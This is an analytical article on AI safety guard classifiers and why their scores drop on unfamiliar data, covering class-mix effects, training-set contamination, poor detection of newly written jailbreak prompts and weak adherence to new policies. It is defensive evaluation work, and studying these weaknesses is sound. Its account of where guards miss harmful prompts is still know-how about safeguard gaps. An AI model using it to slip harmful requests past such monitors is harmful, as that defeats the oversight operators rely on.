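# Why small safety guard models score well on familiar test data and worse on new data

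## Guard models and the two kinds of test score

A guard model is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Many guards also name the rule that the text breaks. Companies run guards alongside chatbots and other AI products. The guard only classifies the text, and the operator's software then blocks, logs or escalates whatever the guard flags. The policy defines what counts as a violation, and its list of harm categories (violence, self-harm, fraud and so on) is called the taxonomy.

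An operator can place a guard before the main model, after it, or in both positions. An input guard checks the user's prompt. Blocking a bad prompt at this stage also saves the cost of running the main model, as *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by Artificial Analysis notes. An output guard checks the response before the user receives it, which matters when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. Online platforms run similar classifiers on users' posts, an older use that involves different text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) notes that people write in a different style and at different lengths from language models, that the harms in their posts are mostly hate speech, and that a chatbot's guard has to judge prompts and responses in pairs.

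Guard checks add delay and cost to every request. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Guards of that size need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed, because a single check takes seconds on an ordinary CPU. Operators therefore want small guards, with up to about 4 billion parameters, provided they are accurate enough.

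### From Llama Guard to the guards of 2026

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues took a general-purpose language model (the base model) and trained it further (fine-tuned it) for this one job on about 10,500 labelled examples. Their base model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the smallest of three sizes, which they chose largely because it was cheaper to run. The guard receives the taxonomy as input along with the text, so an operator can swap in a different taxonomy.

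*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced another 7-billion-parameter guard, with 86,759 training items. Many were jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. On the disguised prompts in the paper's own test set, WildGuard reached an F1 of 85.5, against 46.1 for Llama Guard 2. F1 rises when a guard catches more harm and falls when it flags more harmless text. The test prompts came from the same generation process as much of the training data, which helps WildGuard's score. Google released *ShieldGemma* (2024) a month later in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, reasoning that smaller models suit live filtering and larger ones suit slower, more careful judging.

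Newer guards, some of them tiny, have matched or passed these. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, a guard of 0.6 billion parameters averages an F1 of 88.1 over seven English prompt sets, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard, 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and 70.4 for ShieldGemma (9 billion). But Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose setting, and the Qwen team counted whichever did better on each test set. With either setting used throughout, the guard averages just under 85, slightly below WildGuard.

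Guard models became smaller still in 2026. The 0.3-billion-parameter guard in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) scored 87.7 over five prompt sets, compared with 82.5 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. It also cut the delay per check by a factor of up to 17. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports 90.9 over seven sets for a 0.8-billion-parameter input guard, ahead of open guards of up to 27 billion parameters. The leading guards of 2025 are also losing ground at larger sizes. In *TRACE* (2026), which tests guards on the output of reasoning models, YuFeng-XGuard-8B beat Qwen3Guard-8B, which has the same base model and less than half as much training data.

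### Represented data and transfer data

Averages like these mix two kinds of test data. Represented data are test items whose source, harm categories or policy also appear in the guard's training data. Transfer data come from a source, category, policy, subject or language that the training data lacks. The more common terms in papers are in-domain and out-of-domain, or seen and unseen. GLiGuard's average of 87.7 includes both kinds. Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on WildGuard's public training set, so the WildGuard test set, one of the five in the average, is represented data. The OpenAI moderation set, 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's own rules, is transfer data by source.

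Test data can be new in at least five ways. It may come from a new source, where somebody else collected the items differently, even if the categories and rules are much the same. It may include a harm category that the training taxonomy lacks. For example, the OpenAI set has a separate class for self-harm, but ShieldGemma does not. It may also follow a new policy, which may keep every category and change only what is allowed within them. Inan and colleagues warn that even two perfectly aligned taxonomies can differ in what they allow.

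The subject or platform can be new too. *ExpGuard* (2026) covers moderation in specialised domains. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), the games platform Roblox tests guards against a taxonomy of 23 categories, including kinds of content that other taxonomies underrepresent.

A new language can cause the most visible drop in scores. In the Qwen team's tests on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, whose training data include Arabic, fell from 90.2 to 75.7 in its strict setting. *UniGuard* (2026) examines a kind of new data outside these five, material in an unfamiliar format.

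New test sets usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. The Roblox work uses ToxicChat, SafeRLHF, XSTest and HarmBench as its out-of-domain sets, and these introduce new prompt styles, response formats and harm categories. You can't tell from a low average score on them which of these changes was responsible.

Test data can be held-out samples, which are unseen items from a dataset that also supplied training data, or held-out sources, which are datasets that supplied none. In its original results, Llama Guard scored lower on held-out sources than on held-out samples. Inan and colleagues split their labelled data at random, three quarters for training and one quarter for testing, and scored the guard by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). It scored 0.945 on prompts from the held-out quarter, compared with 0.847 on the OpenAI set and 0.626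 on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts to a public chatbot demo.

The same experiment gives evidence that the OpenAI set is not simply harder than Llama Guard's test prompts. OpenAI's own moderation classifier scored 0.856 on the OpenAI set and only 0.764 on Llama Guard's prompts. Each classifier lost nine or ten points on the other's data, which is hard to explain by a difference in difficulty alone. ToxicChat can't be checked this way because neither developer had trained on it.

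Held-out sources can also be less new than they look. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on the Aegis set after training it on data that included the subsets of older public data that make up Aegis's training half. Any public test also carries a risk of outright contamination, where the training data contains test items or close copies of them.

### The metrics

All the usual scores come from four counts: harmful items the guard flags (true positives, TP), harmful items it misses (false negatives, FN), benign items it flags (false positives, FP) and benign items it lets through (true negatives, TN).

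- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Transfer gap = score on represented data − score on transfer data

The transfer gap is in percentage points and makes sense only for one model and one metric at a time. ShieldGemma's 2-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 82.5 on prompts from Google's own test set, 81.2 on the OpenAI set and 70.4 on ToxicChat, so its transfer gaps are 1.3 points on the OpenAI set and 12.1 on ToxicChat. By AUPRC, the gaps are 0 and 10.9 points, so they depend slightly on the metric.

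Recall depends only on the harmful items in a test set, and the false-positive rate depends only on the benign ones. Precision and F1 depend on both groups, so they can change with the ratio of harmful to benign items.

### Three ways for the data to shift

Here x is a text and y is its correct label. Three things can change between training and testing, or between one test and another: the distribution of texts, P(x); the share of harmful items, P(y); and the rule for labeling texts, P(y|x). All three often change together in real test sets.

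A change in P(x) means that the guard gets text of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data, while the rules stay the same. The OpenAI set is an example for any chatbot guard, because its texts come from a web crawl and resemble neither user prompts nor model answers. Google's team had to give them to ShieldGemma as responses to an empty prompt. Rao and colleagues measured the effect by removing real users' prompts from WildGuard's training data. These 1,888 prompts made up only about 2% of the data, but F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points without them. This is good evidence that the style of the input matters, though the prompts also carried labels from OpenAI's moderation service and so may have taught the guard a slightly different rule.

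A change in P(y) is easier to overlook. For example, a guard with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 might be run on two tests of 1,000 items that differ only in their proportions of harmful and benign items. The harmful items are equally hard to recognise in both tests, and so are the benign ones.

| | 50% harmful | 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
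| Benign items flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

If the first test used represented data and the second used transfer data, the transfer gap would be 41 points even though the guard behaved the same way on both. The second test has so many benign items that the same 10% error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones.

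The share of harmful prompts varies this much between standard test sets. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts 754 harmful prompts among the 1,699 in WildGuard's test set, or 44%. In ToxicChat's test set the share is roughly 7%, according to Artificial Analysis. The imaginary guard would score about 0.83 on WildGuard's set and 0.51 on ToxicChat's. A difference in the share of harmful items could also explain all of ShieldGemma's 12-point gap on ToxicChat, since about 41% of the items in Google's own test set are harmful. The gap could be larger for an operator who fixes one threshold in advance, because the published figures are optimal F1 scores, meaning that Google's team set the flagging threshold to suit each test set.

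Reporting accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, doesn't solve the problem. The Do-Not-Answer set, as Li and colleagues use it, has 854 safe responses and 85 unsafe ones, so a program that labelled every response safe would have an accuracy of 91%. Their 8-billion-parameter guard has an accuracy of 92.28% on this set, but an F1 of only 47.06.

When P(y|x) changes, the same text gets a different correct label because the people who wrote the test defined unsafe content differently. Qwen3Guard makes this easy to see because it has a middle label, controversial, which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting counts as safe. The 0.6-billion-parameter version scores 90.8 strict and 76.9 loose on Aegis. On the OpenAI set, the loose score is higher, at 77.6 compared with 66.5 strict. Under the strict setting, the score drops 24.3 points from Aegis to the OpenAI set. Switching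 to the loose setting for the OpenAI set, as OpenAI's more permissive rules suggest, reduces that drop by 11.1 points.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, changed only the labels. Most of their 79,331 test items have a toxicity score between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed label, so the evaluators have to choose the score above which an item counts as unsafe. As they raised that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the F1 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard fell from 0.819 to 0.494, even though it flagged the same items each time, about two thirds of the total. Raising the cut-off also reduced the share of items labelled unsafe from 90.6% to 24.5%, so the fall in F1 reflects shifts in both P(y|x) and P(y).

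Disputed labels raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of the guard's apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. That may be true, but the developer wrote its own policy, and a label that is correct under a benchmark's policy can be wrong under the developer's.

A guard can also score higher on new data than on familiar data. Li and colleagues' guard has an average accuracy of 86.36% on the test halves of four datasets it was trained on, and 93.11% on four datasets whose source and policy were new to it, so its transfer gap is −6.75 points. The new datasets are probably easier, because the base model, Qwen3-8B, shows the same pattern without any guard training, with 83.87% and 92.70%. Compared with the base model, guard training added about 2.5 points on the represented data and 0.4 on the transfer data. This comparison is rough, because the base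 model already scored above 97% on two of the four new datasets and had little room to improve there.

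## Guards tested on public prompts and on newly written ones

Guards may have been trained on prompts from any public test set, so a much lower score on newly written prompts may mean that familiarity raised the public score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones.

The public prompts came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful and benign requests; two jailbreak collections, one published by TrustAIRLab and the other by a user called jackhhao; and OpenAssistant, a set of ordinary conversations. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on these prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

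| Guard | Overall accuracy, % (95% interval) | Public prompts, % | New prompts, % | Transfer gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 (52.9–58.0) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9 (57.4–62.5) | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 (45.9–51.0) | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7 (52.2–57.2) | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 (78.9–83.0) | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 |
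| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4 (59.9–64.8) | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7 (58.2–63.3) | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 (80.8–84.8) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 (83.4–87.1) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 |

The tenth guard, a community copy of the original Llama Guard, had an overall accuracy of 38.0% (35.5–40.5), and Young leaves it out of the table of gaps. Only two of the ten guards are small, LlamaGuard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B.

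The intervals in the table are for all 1,445 prompts combined. Scores on the 145 new prompts are less certain, with a margin of about 8 points either way. Qwen3Guard-8B's gap between public and new prompts is far too large to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from roughly 49 to 65 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's gap could be zero, so Young's claim that all the models degrade substantially on new prompts is too strong for this guard.

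### How much of the gap comes from the class mix

The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are harmful. The public set almost certainly had 800 harmful prompts and 500 benign ones, which makes it 62% harmful. The public counts are inferred because Young's dataset table doesn't add up. Across both sets, its rows sum to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total, and to 610 benign prompts where the total row has 510. A later table of error rates also has 510 benign prompts, and that number reproduces the published overall accuracies, while 610 does not.

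That difference alone can create a gap. A guard that passed every prompt would be right on 38.5% of the public set and 6.9% of the new one, a gap of 31.6 points. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 31.6 points higher on the new set.

Recall avoids this problem because it depends only on the harmful prompts. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the other figures narrow it to a small range for each. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those were benign, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%. It caught about 767 of the 935 harmful prompts overall, so it caught 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or 90–91%. The same arithmetic works for the other guards.

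| Guard | Accuracy on benign prompts, % | Recall on public prompts, % | Recall on new prompts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 64.1 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.9 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.3 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 89.8 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
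| WildGuard-7B | 91.8 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |

The class mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard-8B's gap. It classified about 91% of benign prompts and about 91% of harmful public prompts correctly, so a different ratio would hardly have changed its public score. WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B also lost more than 30 points of recall. But the class mix explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its accuracy fell because the new set had so few benign prompts for it to pass.

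Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's recall didn't clearly change either, but it was only about 50% to begin with. The guard scored higher than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts (49.7% to 33.8%), and Young suggests it may be the better choice where operators expect new attacks. But labelling prompts by coin toss would also score about 50% on both sets, and flagging every prompt would score 93% on a set that is 93% harmful. Granite-Guardian was also wrong on a third of the benign prompts.

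Some of those errors may be missing verdicts rather than wrong ones. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and, in a separate error analysis, that it allowed only 12.5%. The remaining 38% were probably outputs with no readable verdict, which the scoring counted as errors. In 11.1% of its responses, the guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it. ShieldGemma-2B's overall accuracy also varied with the set-up, from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates for presenting the same prompts.

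### Contamination, familiar style or harder prompts

Young suggests that the largest gaps may come from contamination, but concedes that the experiment can't prove it. This is possible because detector developers do train on these public collections. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) used both of Young's jailbreak collections as training data, along with a smaller third set. Removing duplicates cut the combined total from 2,197 jailbreaks to 1,580, so a guard trained on one collection may also have been trained on items from another.

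Nobody outside Alibaba can easily check whether Qwen3Guard was trained on the public test prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists synthetic prompts among the model's 1.19 million training examples. Language models produced these from seed prompts, but the report doesn't identify the source of the seeds. WildGuard would be easier to check because the *WildGuard* paper itemises the training data by source, though Young didn't search that data for the test prompts. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) also describes its training data in detail, but it covers an earlier version of the model than the two Young tested.

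A guard can also do well on public jailbreaks without having seen those exact prompts. About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts came from the two jailbreak collections, and Qwen3Guard's taxonomy has a category for jailbreaks. Its training data therefore represents this type of prompt, even if none of the 700 was in the training set. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses the term "distributional contamination" for new test items that follow a pattern common in training, which a search for copied text would miss.

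The new prompts may also be harder. Young describes the public ones as easier to detect, but the recall figures are mixed evidence for this, because two guards caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Some of the new prompts are also labeled under a different policy. For example, Young counts a prompt asking a shop for a refund outside its return period as harmful, but it is hard to place in any of Qwen3Guard's nine categories. The annotators' high agreement on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89) doesn't rule out such a mismatch.

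It is also unclear how the program scored Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", because Young's description of how it read each verdict doesn't mention that label. Qwen3Guard is most likely to use the label on borderline prompts, so its score on the new set could depend on whether the program counted "controversial" as unsafe.

A cleaner test would compare familiar and unfamiliar items within one benchmark. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) does roughly this for HERALD, a detector that follows a prompt through a language model's layers. HERALD's training and test sets both draw on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The evaluators picked out 412 test prompts that shared very little wording with the training data and used types of attack absent from it. The detector's score fell only modestly on these prompts, which suggests that shared sources account for some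 of its performance but not most of it. This result covers only one detector and doesn't rule out a larger effect in Qwen3Guard.

In one proven case of contamination, the gap was 33 to 44 points. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data contained 899 of the 900 items in a test set called PL-Guard. The classifier had an F1 of 0.997 on PL-Guard, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 on four other test sets after exact copies were removed. Its developers had used the whole of PL-Guard as a training source and noticed only when they audited their sources. Memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap. In one of the other four sets, the posts labelled neutral are full of profanity, and the classifier flagged 85.5% of them.

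### A perfect score and a score of zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. A detector with 184 million parameters from the security company Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that were generated by a language model and partly overlap with public data. Its F1 was 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which Neves and colleagues describe as unseen. They take the drop as evidence of memorisation.

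A simpler explanation is that Protect AI built the detector for a different task. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override an application's instructions, and warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of direct requests for harmful content, which are neither prompt injections nor jailbreak attacks. The zero therefore mostly measures transfer to a new category, and is weak evidence about how the detector handles unseen prompt injections.

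The F1 of zero is also too low under the paper's own method. Neves and colleagues ranked the detectors by their best F1 over all thresholds. Half of the prompts in JailbreakBench are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The published figure therefore probably comes from a single threshold at which the detector flagged almost nothing. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, was 0.600, which is poor but better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

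GuardNet's own result looks weaker against the same baseline. This 47-million-parameter detector's F1 fell from 0.923 on the 50 prompts to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, where it flagged 53% of the benign prompts. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 less than 5 points lower.

JailbreakBench may also have been in the detectors' training data. Young counts it among the public prompts that guards may have trained on, and Neves and colleagues don't report searching the detectors' training data for either test.

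Protect AI's own figures show a much smaller transfer gap on the task the detector was built for. The detector's F1 fell 4.4 points, from 0.999 on the evaluation data to 0.955 on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. Almost all of the loss was in precision, which fell from 99.9% to 91.6%, while recall stayed above 99.7%. The company chose the new datasets itself, so they may be easier than ones an outsider would choose. Other tests of this detector may be contaminated. *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, the data release for a thesis, reports significant overlap between the training sets of several classifiers, including Protect AI's, and the prompts in widely used testing tools.

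### Searching the training data for test items

Developers can settle part of the question by searching their own training data. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, published such an audit for a 0.6-billion-parameter guard that they had trained on 464,092 Russian and English examples. It worked as follows:

1. Before training, they compared candidate examples with four of their own test sets, using sequences of three words. An earlier rule based on four-character sequences had thrown out 92–96% of the candidates, so they dropped it.
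2. After training, they compared nearly every test set in their results with all 736,803 texts in the training corpus. They counted a test item as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly, or if a large share of its word sequences (about 70% or more) appeared in one. For short items, they accepted only exact matches.
3. They checked the search by planting test items in the corpus. It found full copies with a perfect overlap score, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still scored at least 0.70.
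4. They removed overlapping items from the test sets and scored the guard again.

Four test sets had substantial overlap.

| Test set | Overlap with training data | Score on the full set | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | at least 27.1% | recall 0.999 | changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.823 | 0.823 without exact copies, 0.809 under the strictest rule |
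| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | recall 0.806 | 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 about 0.51 | changes by 0.017 |

Aegis 2.0 was one of the sets the developers filtered the corpus against before training, but 176 of its prompts still had meaningful word-for-word copies there. A strict filter had removed too many of the benign Russian examples they had paired with harmful ones on the same topic, so for most of the corpus they deleted only exact copies of whole messages and flagged near matches without deleting them.

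The scores hardly moved, which is good evidence that this guard's result on Aegis 2.0 doesn't depend on memorising particular prompts. The Russian prompt-injection result is less informative, because the guard missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks in the full set and removing items could hardly change its recall. The fall on S-Eval is also ambiguous, because the developers removed a whole category of attack on which recall was 0.996, leaving a harder test. In every set, the remaining items share a source and a style with the removed ones. Measuring any advantage this gives the guard would require retraining it without that source.

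The search also can't find translated copies. The English prompt-injection set is a translation of the Russian one, yet its measured overlap was only 0.07%. Comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, could catch translations and paraphrases but also produces false matches. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) warns that computer security texts resemble one another by default, which can inflate contamination estimates.

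A guard can score better on tests its own developers wrote, even if no test items were copied into its training data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third of 35 guards across nineteen groups of tests, including three that its developers had written and used during development. On the sixteen public groups alone, it ranked fifth.

Oblakov and colleagues also set aside 156 Russian attack dialogues before development and tested the finished guard on them once. It caught 142, a recall of 0.910, compared with 0.999 on the overlapping Russian set, but most of the reserved attacks were jailbreaks, and the guard caught all 22 prompt injections.

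The larger failure was on harmless text. The guard flagged 40 of the 71 safe responses in the reserved set, a false-positive rate of 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on the two response sets used during development. The sample is small, but the lower end of the 95% interval is still 45%. Young's test could hardly have measured a failure like this, because only 10 of its 145 new prompts were benign.

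## Guards given a policy they were not trained on

A guard can follow a new policy without retraining only if its verdict depends on the policy text it receives. Developers usually train a guard on one policy, with the same categories and definitions in every example. The guard can then learn which prompts count as unsafe without using the policy text, in which case it will keep applying the old rules when an operator supplies new ones.

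In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested five guards for this problem. They ran each guard and its base model on test sets with familiar and unfamiliar policies. The familiar policy is the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. The Aegis 2.0 and AILuminate test sets follow it closely. The main unfamiliar policy comes from FinancialRisk, which has 2,333 test prompts in eight categories written for financial firms. Do-Not-Answer falls in between, because its 939 prompts cover illegal activity and other familiar harms but also new categories, such as treating a chatbot as a human. Every prompt in AILuminate and Do-Not-Answer is harmful, so they measure only recall.

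The financial policy and a general one forbid different things. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues developed the original dataset at Bloomberg for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers, and describe the work in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025). They note that AILuminate accepts specialised advice, including financial advice, if it comes with a disclaimer, whereas a broker may face much stricter rules on what it recommends and to whom. They found that open guards missed most of the risks in their taxonomy, but a guard can miss a prompt either because the prompt is hard or because the rule is new.

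### Guards compared with their base models

Comparing the guard with its base model helps separate these two explanations. The base model gets the same prompts and policy but hasn't had the guard training. If the FinancialRisk prompts are harder, or their labels less reliable, the base model's score should fall too. A drop only in the guard's score would suggest that its training is the cause.

| Guard | Guard's F1, Aegis to FinancialRisk | Base model's F1, Aegis to FinancialRisk | Transfer gap in F1, guard / base | Fall in recall, guard / base |
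|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 0.73 to 0.58 | 0.72 to 0.54 | 15 / 18 | 9 / 0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.77 to 0.65 | 0.83 to 0.81 | 12 / 2 | 11 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 to 0.65 | 0.82 to 0.81 | 19 / 1 | 34 / 20 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 to 0.70 | 0.84 to 0.80 | 14 / 4 | 18 / 11 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.1-8B | 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 2 / −3 | 16 / 2 |

These figures come from the paper's results tables. Its text reports a fall of more than 24 points, but the largest F1 drop from Aegis to FinancialRisk in the tables is 19 points, for ShieldGemma-2B. Its base model lost only 1 point, so harder prompts can't explain much of that drop. Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard and Google's 9-billion-parameter guard each lost 10 points more than their base models.

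Granite-Guardian-3.1-8B has a gap of only 2 points, but its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.74, while its base model's recall hardly changed. Its F1 held up because its precision rose from 0.80 to 0.96. An operator who cares mainly about missed violations would see a substantial loss in this guard too.

The pattern is different in the smallest pair, where the 1-billion-parameter base model lost more F1 than LlamaGuard-3-1B. But this base model is a poor control because it flagged almost everything. On FinancialRisk it caught 98% of the harmful prompts, and only 38% of its flags were correct. At most about 39% of the prompts are therefore harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of no more than 0.56, close to the model's 0.54. In Aegis's training half, 51% of the prompts are harmful. If the test half is similar, much of the base model's 18-point gap comes from FinancialRisk having a smaller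 share of harmful prompts.

The size of the loss also depends on the category. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed 73% of the FinancialRisk prompts labelled as inappropriate language, while its base model missed almost none. The MLCommons taxonomy has no category for profanity, but Aegis does, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on Aegis missed only 11% of these prompts. The same model missed 92% of the prompts on financial services impartiality, one of the categories least like its training policy.

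Liu and colleagues conclude that general models consistently beat specialised guards on unseen policies. On FinancialRisk, the base model gave better safe or unsafe verdicts than its guard in four of the five pairs. However, the guard had the higher F1 for naming the violated category in four of the five pairs. ShieldGemma-2B scored 0.44 and its base model 0.19, but some of the other differences were small. Guard training therefore doesn't always damage a model's ability to use a new list of categories, although on Do-Not-Answer every base model named categories better than its guard.

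The guards also differ from their base models in more than training. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian check one category at a time and flag the prompt if any check is positive, while their base models receive the whole policy at once. FinancialRisk has eight categories and Aegis has twelve, so these guards get fewer chances to flag a FinancialRisk prompt. Aegis also counts as "seen" only loosely for ShieldGemma, whose training covers only four types of harm.

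A guard can also recognise a violation but let it through because its threshold is too high for the new policy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested guards on violations of regulations such as data-protection law. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 rose from 0.158 to 0.804 when they reset its threshold using ten labelled pairs of examples. Liu and colleagues report results at only one threshold for each guard, so resetting the thresholds could recover some of the 19 points.

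### Do guards use the policy text?

A more direct test is to change the policy but not the text and check whether the verdict changes. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took unsafe examples that came with a list of rules and removed only the rules that each example violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to accept custom policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases, while the general model Qwen3-4B switched in 64%.

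Li, Zhao and Xiao take this as evidence that guard training eroded the ability to follow a policy. However, the two models differ in size, and Qwen3-4B is not the base model of DynaGuard-8B. Qwen3-4B also had an F1 of only 26.9 with the full list of rules, so part of its higher rate may come from a general tendency to answer "safe". DynaGuard-8B's 36% is still a poor result by itself, because the guard kept flagging most of the examples after the rule against them was removed. The guard did use the policy to some extent, since its F1 fell from 56.6 to below 6 when the researchers removed the entire list.

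The order of the rules affects the verdict, though it shouldn't. When Li, Zhao and Xiao rearranged the rules, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on another policy benchmark fell from 81.65% to 74.23%.

Sadhu and colleagues trained their own guard, LPG-4B, with a different list of rules for each example. The guard also names the rule that the text breaks. When they replaced the violated rule with a version that permitted the same conduct, LPG-4B changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. Yet it identified the position of the relevant rule in the list 91–95% of the time. LPG-4B is evidently better at finding the relevant rule than at working out whether the text breaks it.

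Sadhu and colleagues also built a test that a model can't pass by reading only the rule or only the case. Each of its 200 templates has two rules and two cases, and each case breaks one rule but complies with the other. For example, one rule might require a firm to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. Records kept for 400 days break only the first rule, and records kept for 30 days break only the second. LPG-4B had an AUROC of 0.535 on this test, barely better than guessing.

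Guard training may not have caused the failure, because a general 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately. It did far better when it could reason in writing first. The correct labels also depend on comparing numbers, so the test may partly measure arithmetic. Many violations of a content policy can be identified without comparing numbers.

Training on a single policy does the clearest damage in image moderation. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes guards fine-tuned on one of five policy levels and tested on all five. A guard trained at one extreme labeled everything "safe" and scored 0% at the other four levels. Reinforcement learning on the same data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

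### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to vary the policy during training. Their method, Augmented Policy Training, makes a second copy of every training example with a different policy attached. The process for their guards was as follows:

1. They took 24,096 prompts from the training half of Aegis 2.0, each with the same policy of twelve numbered categories and a correct answer.
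2. For each of the 12,206 unsafe prompts, they deleted between one and five categories at random from the copy's policy. They always kept at least one category that the prompt violated. They then renumbered the remaining categories and updated the answer to match. This is category deletion.
3. For the 11,890 safe prompts, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change the policy so that the prompt would violate it. The model could rewrite the definition of an existing category or add a thirteenth category. This is guideline editing, and it produced 7,752 new unsafe examples: 2,964 with a rewritten definition and 4,788 with an added category.
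4. The other 4,138 safe prompts went through category deletion and kept the answer "safe".
5. They fine-tuned the base model on the originals and copies together, 48,192 examples in all.

An invented example for each edit, with a shortened policy, shows how the correct answer changes:

| Edit | Prompt | Policy before | Answer before | Policy after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category deletion | "Find the home address of the woman who reviewed my restaurant." | 1 Violence, 2 Weapons, 3 Drugs, 4 Privacy | Unsafe, category 4 | 1 Drugs, 2 Privacy | Unsafe, category 2 |
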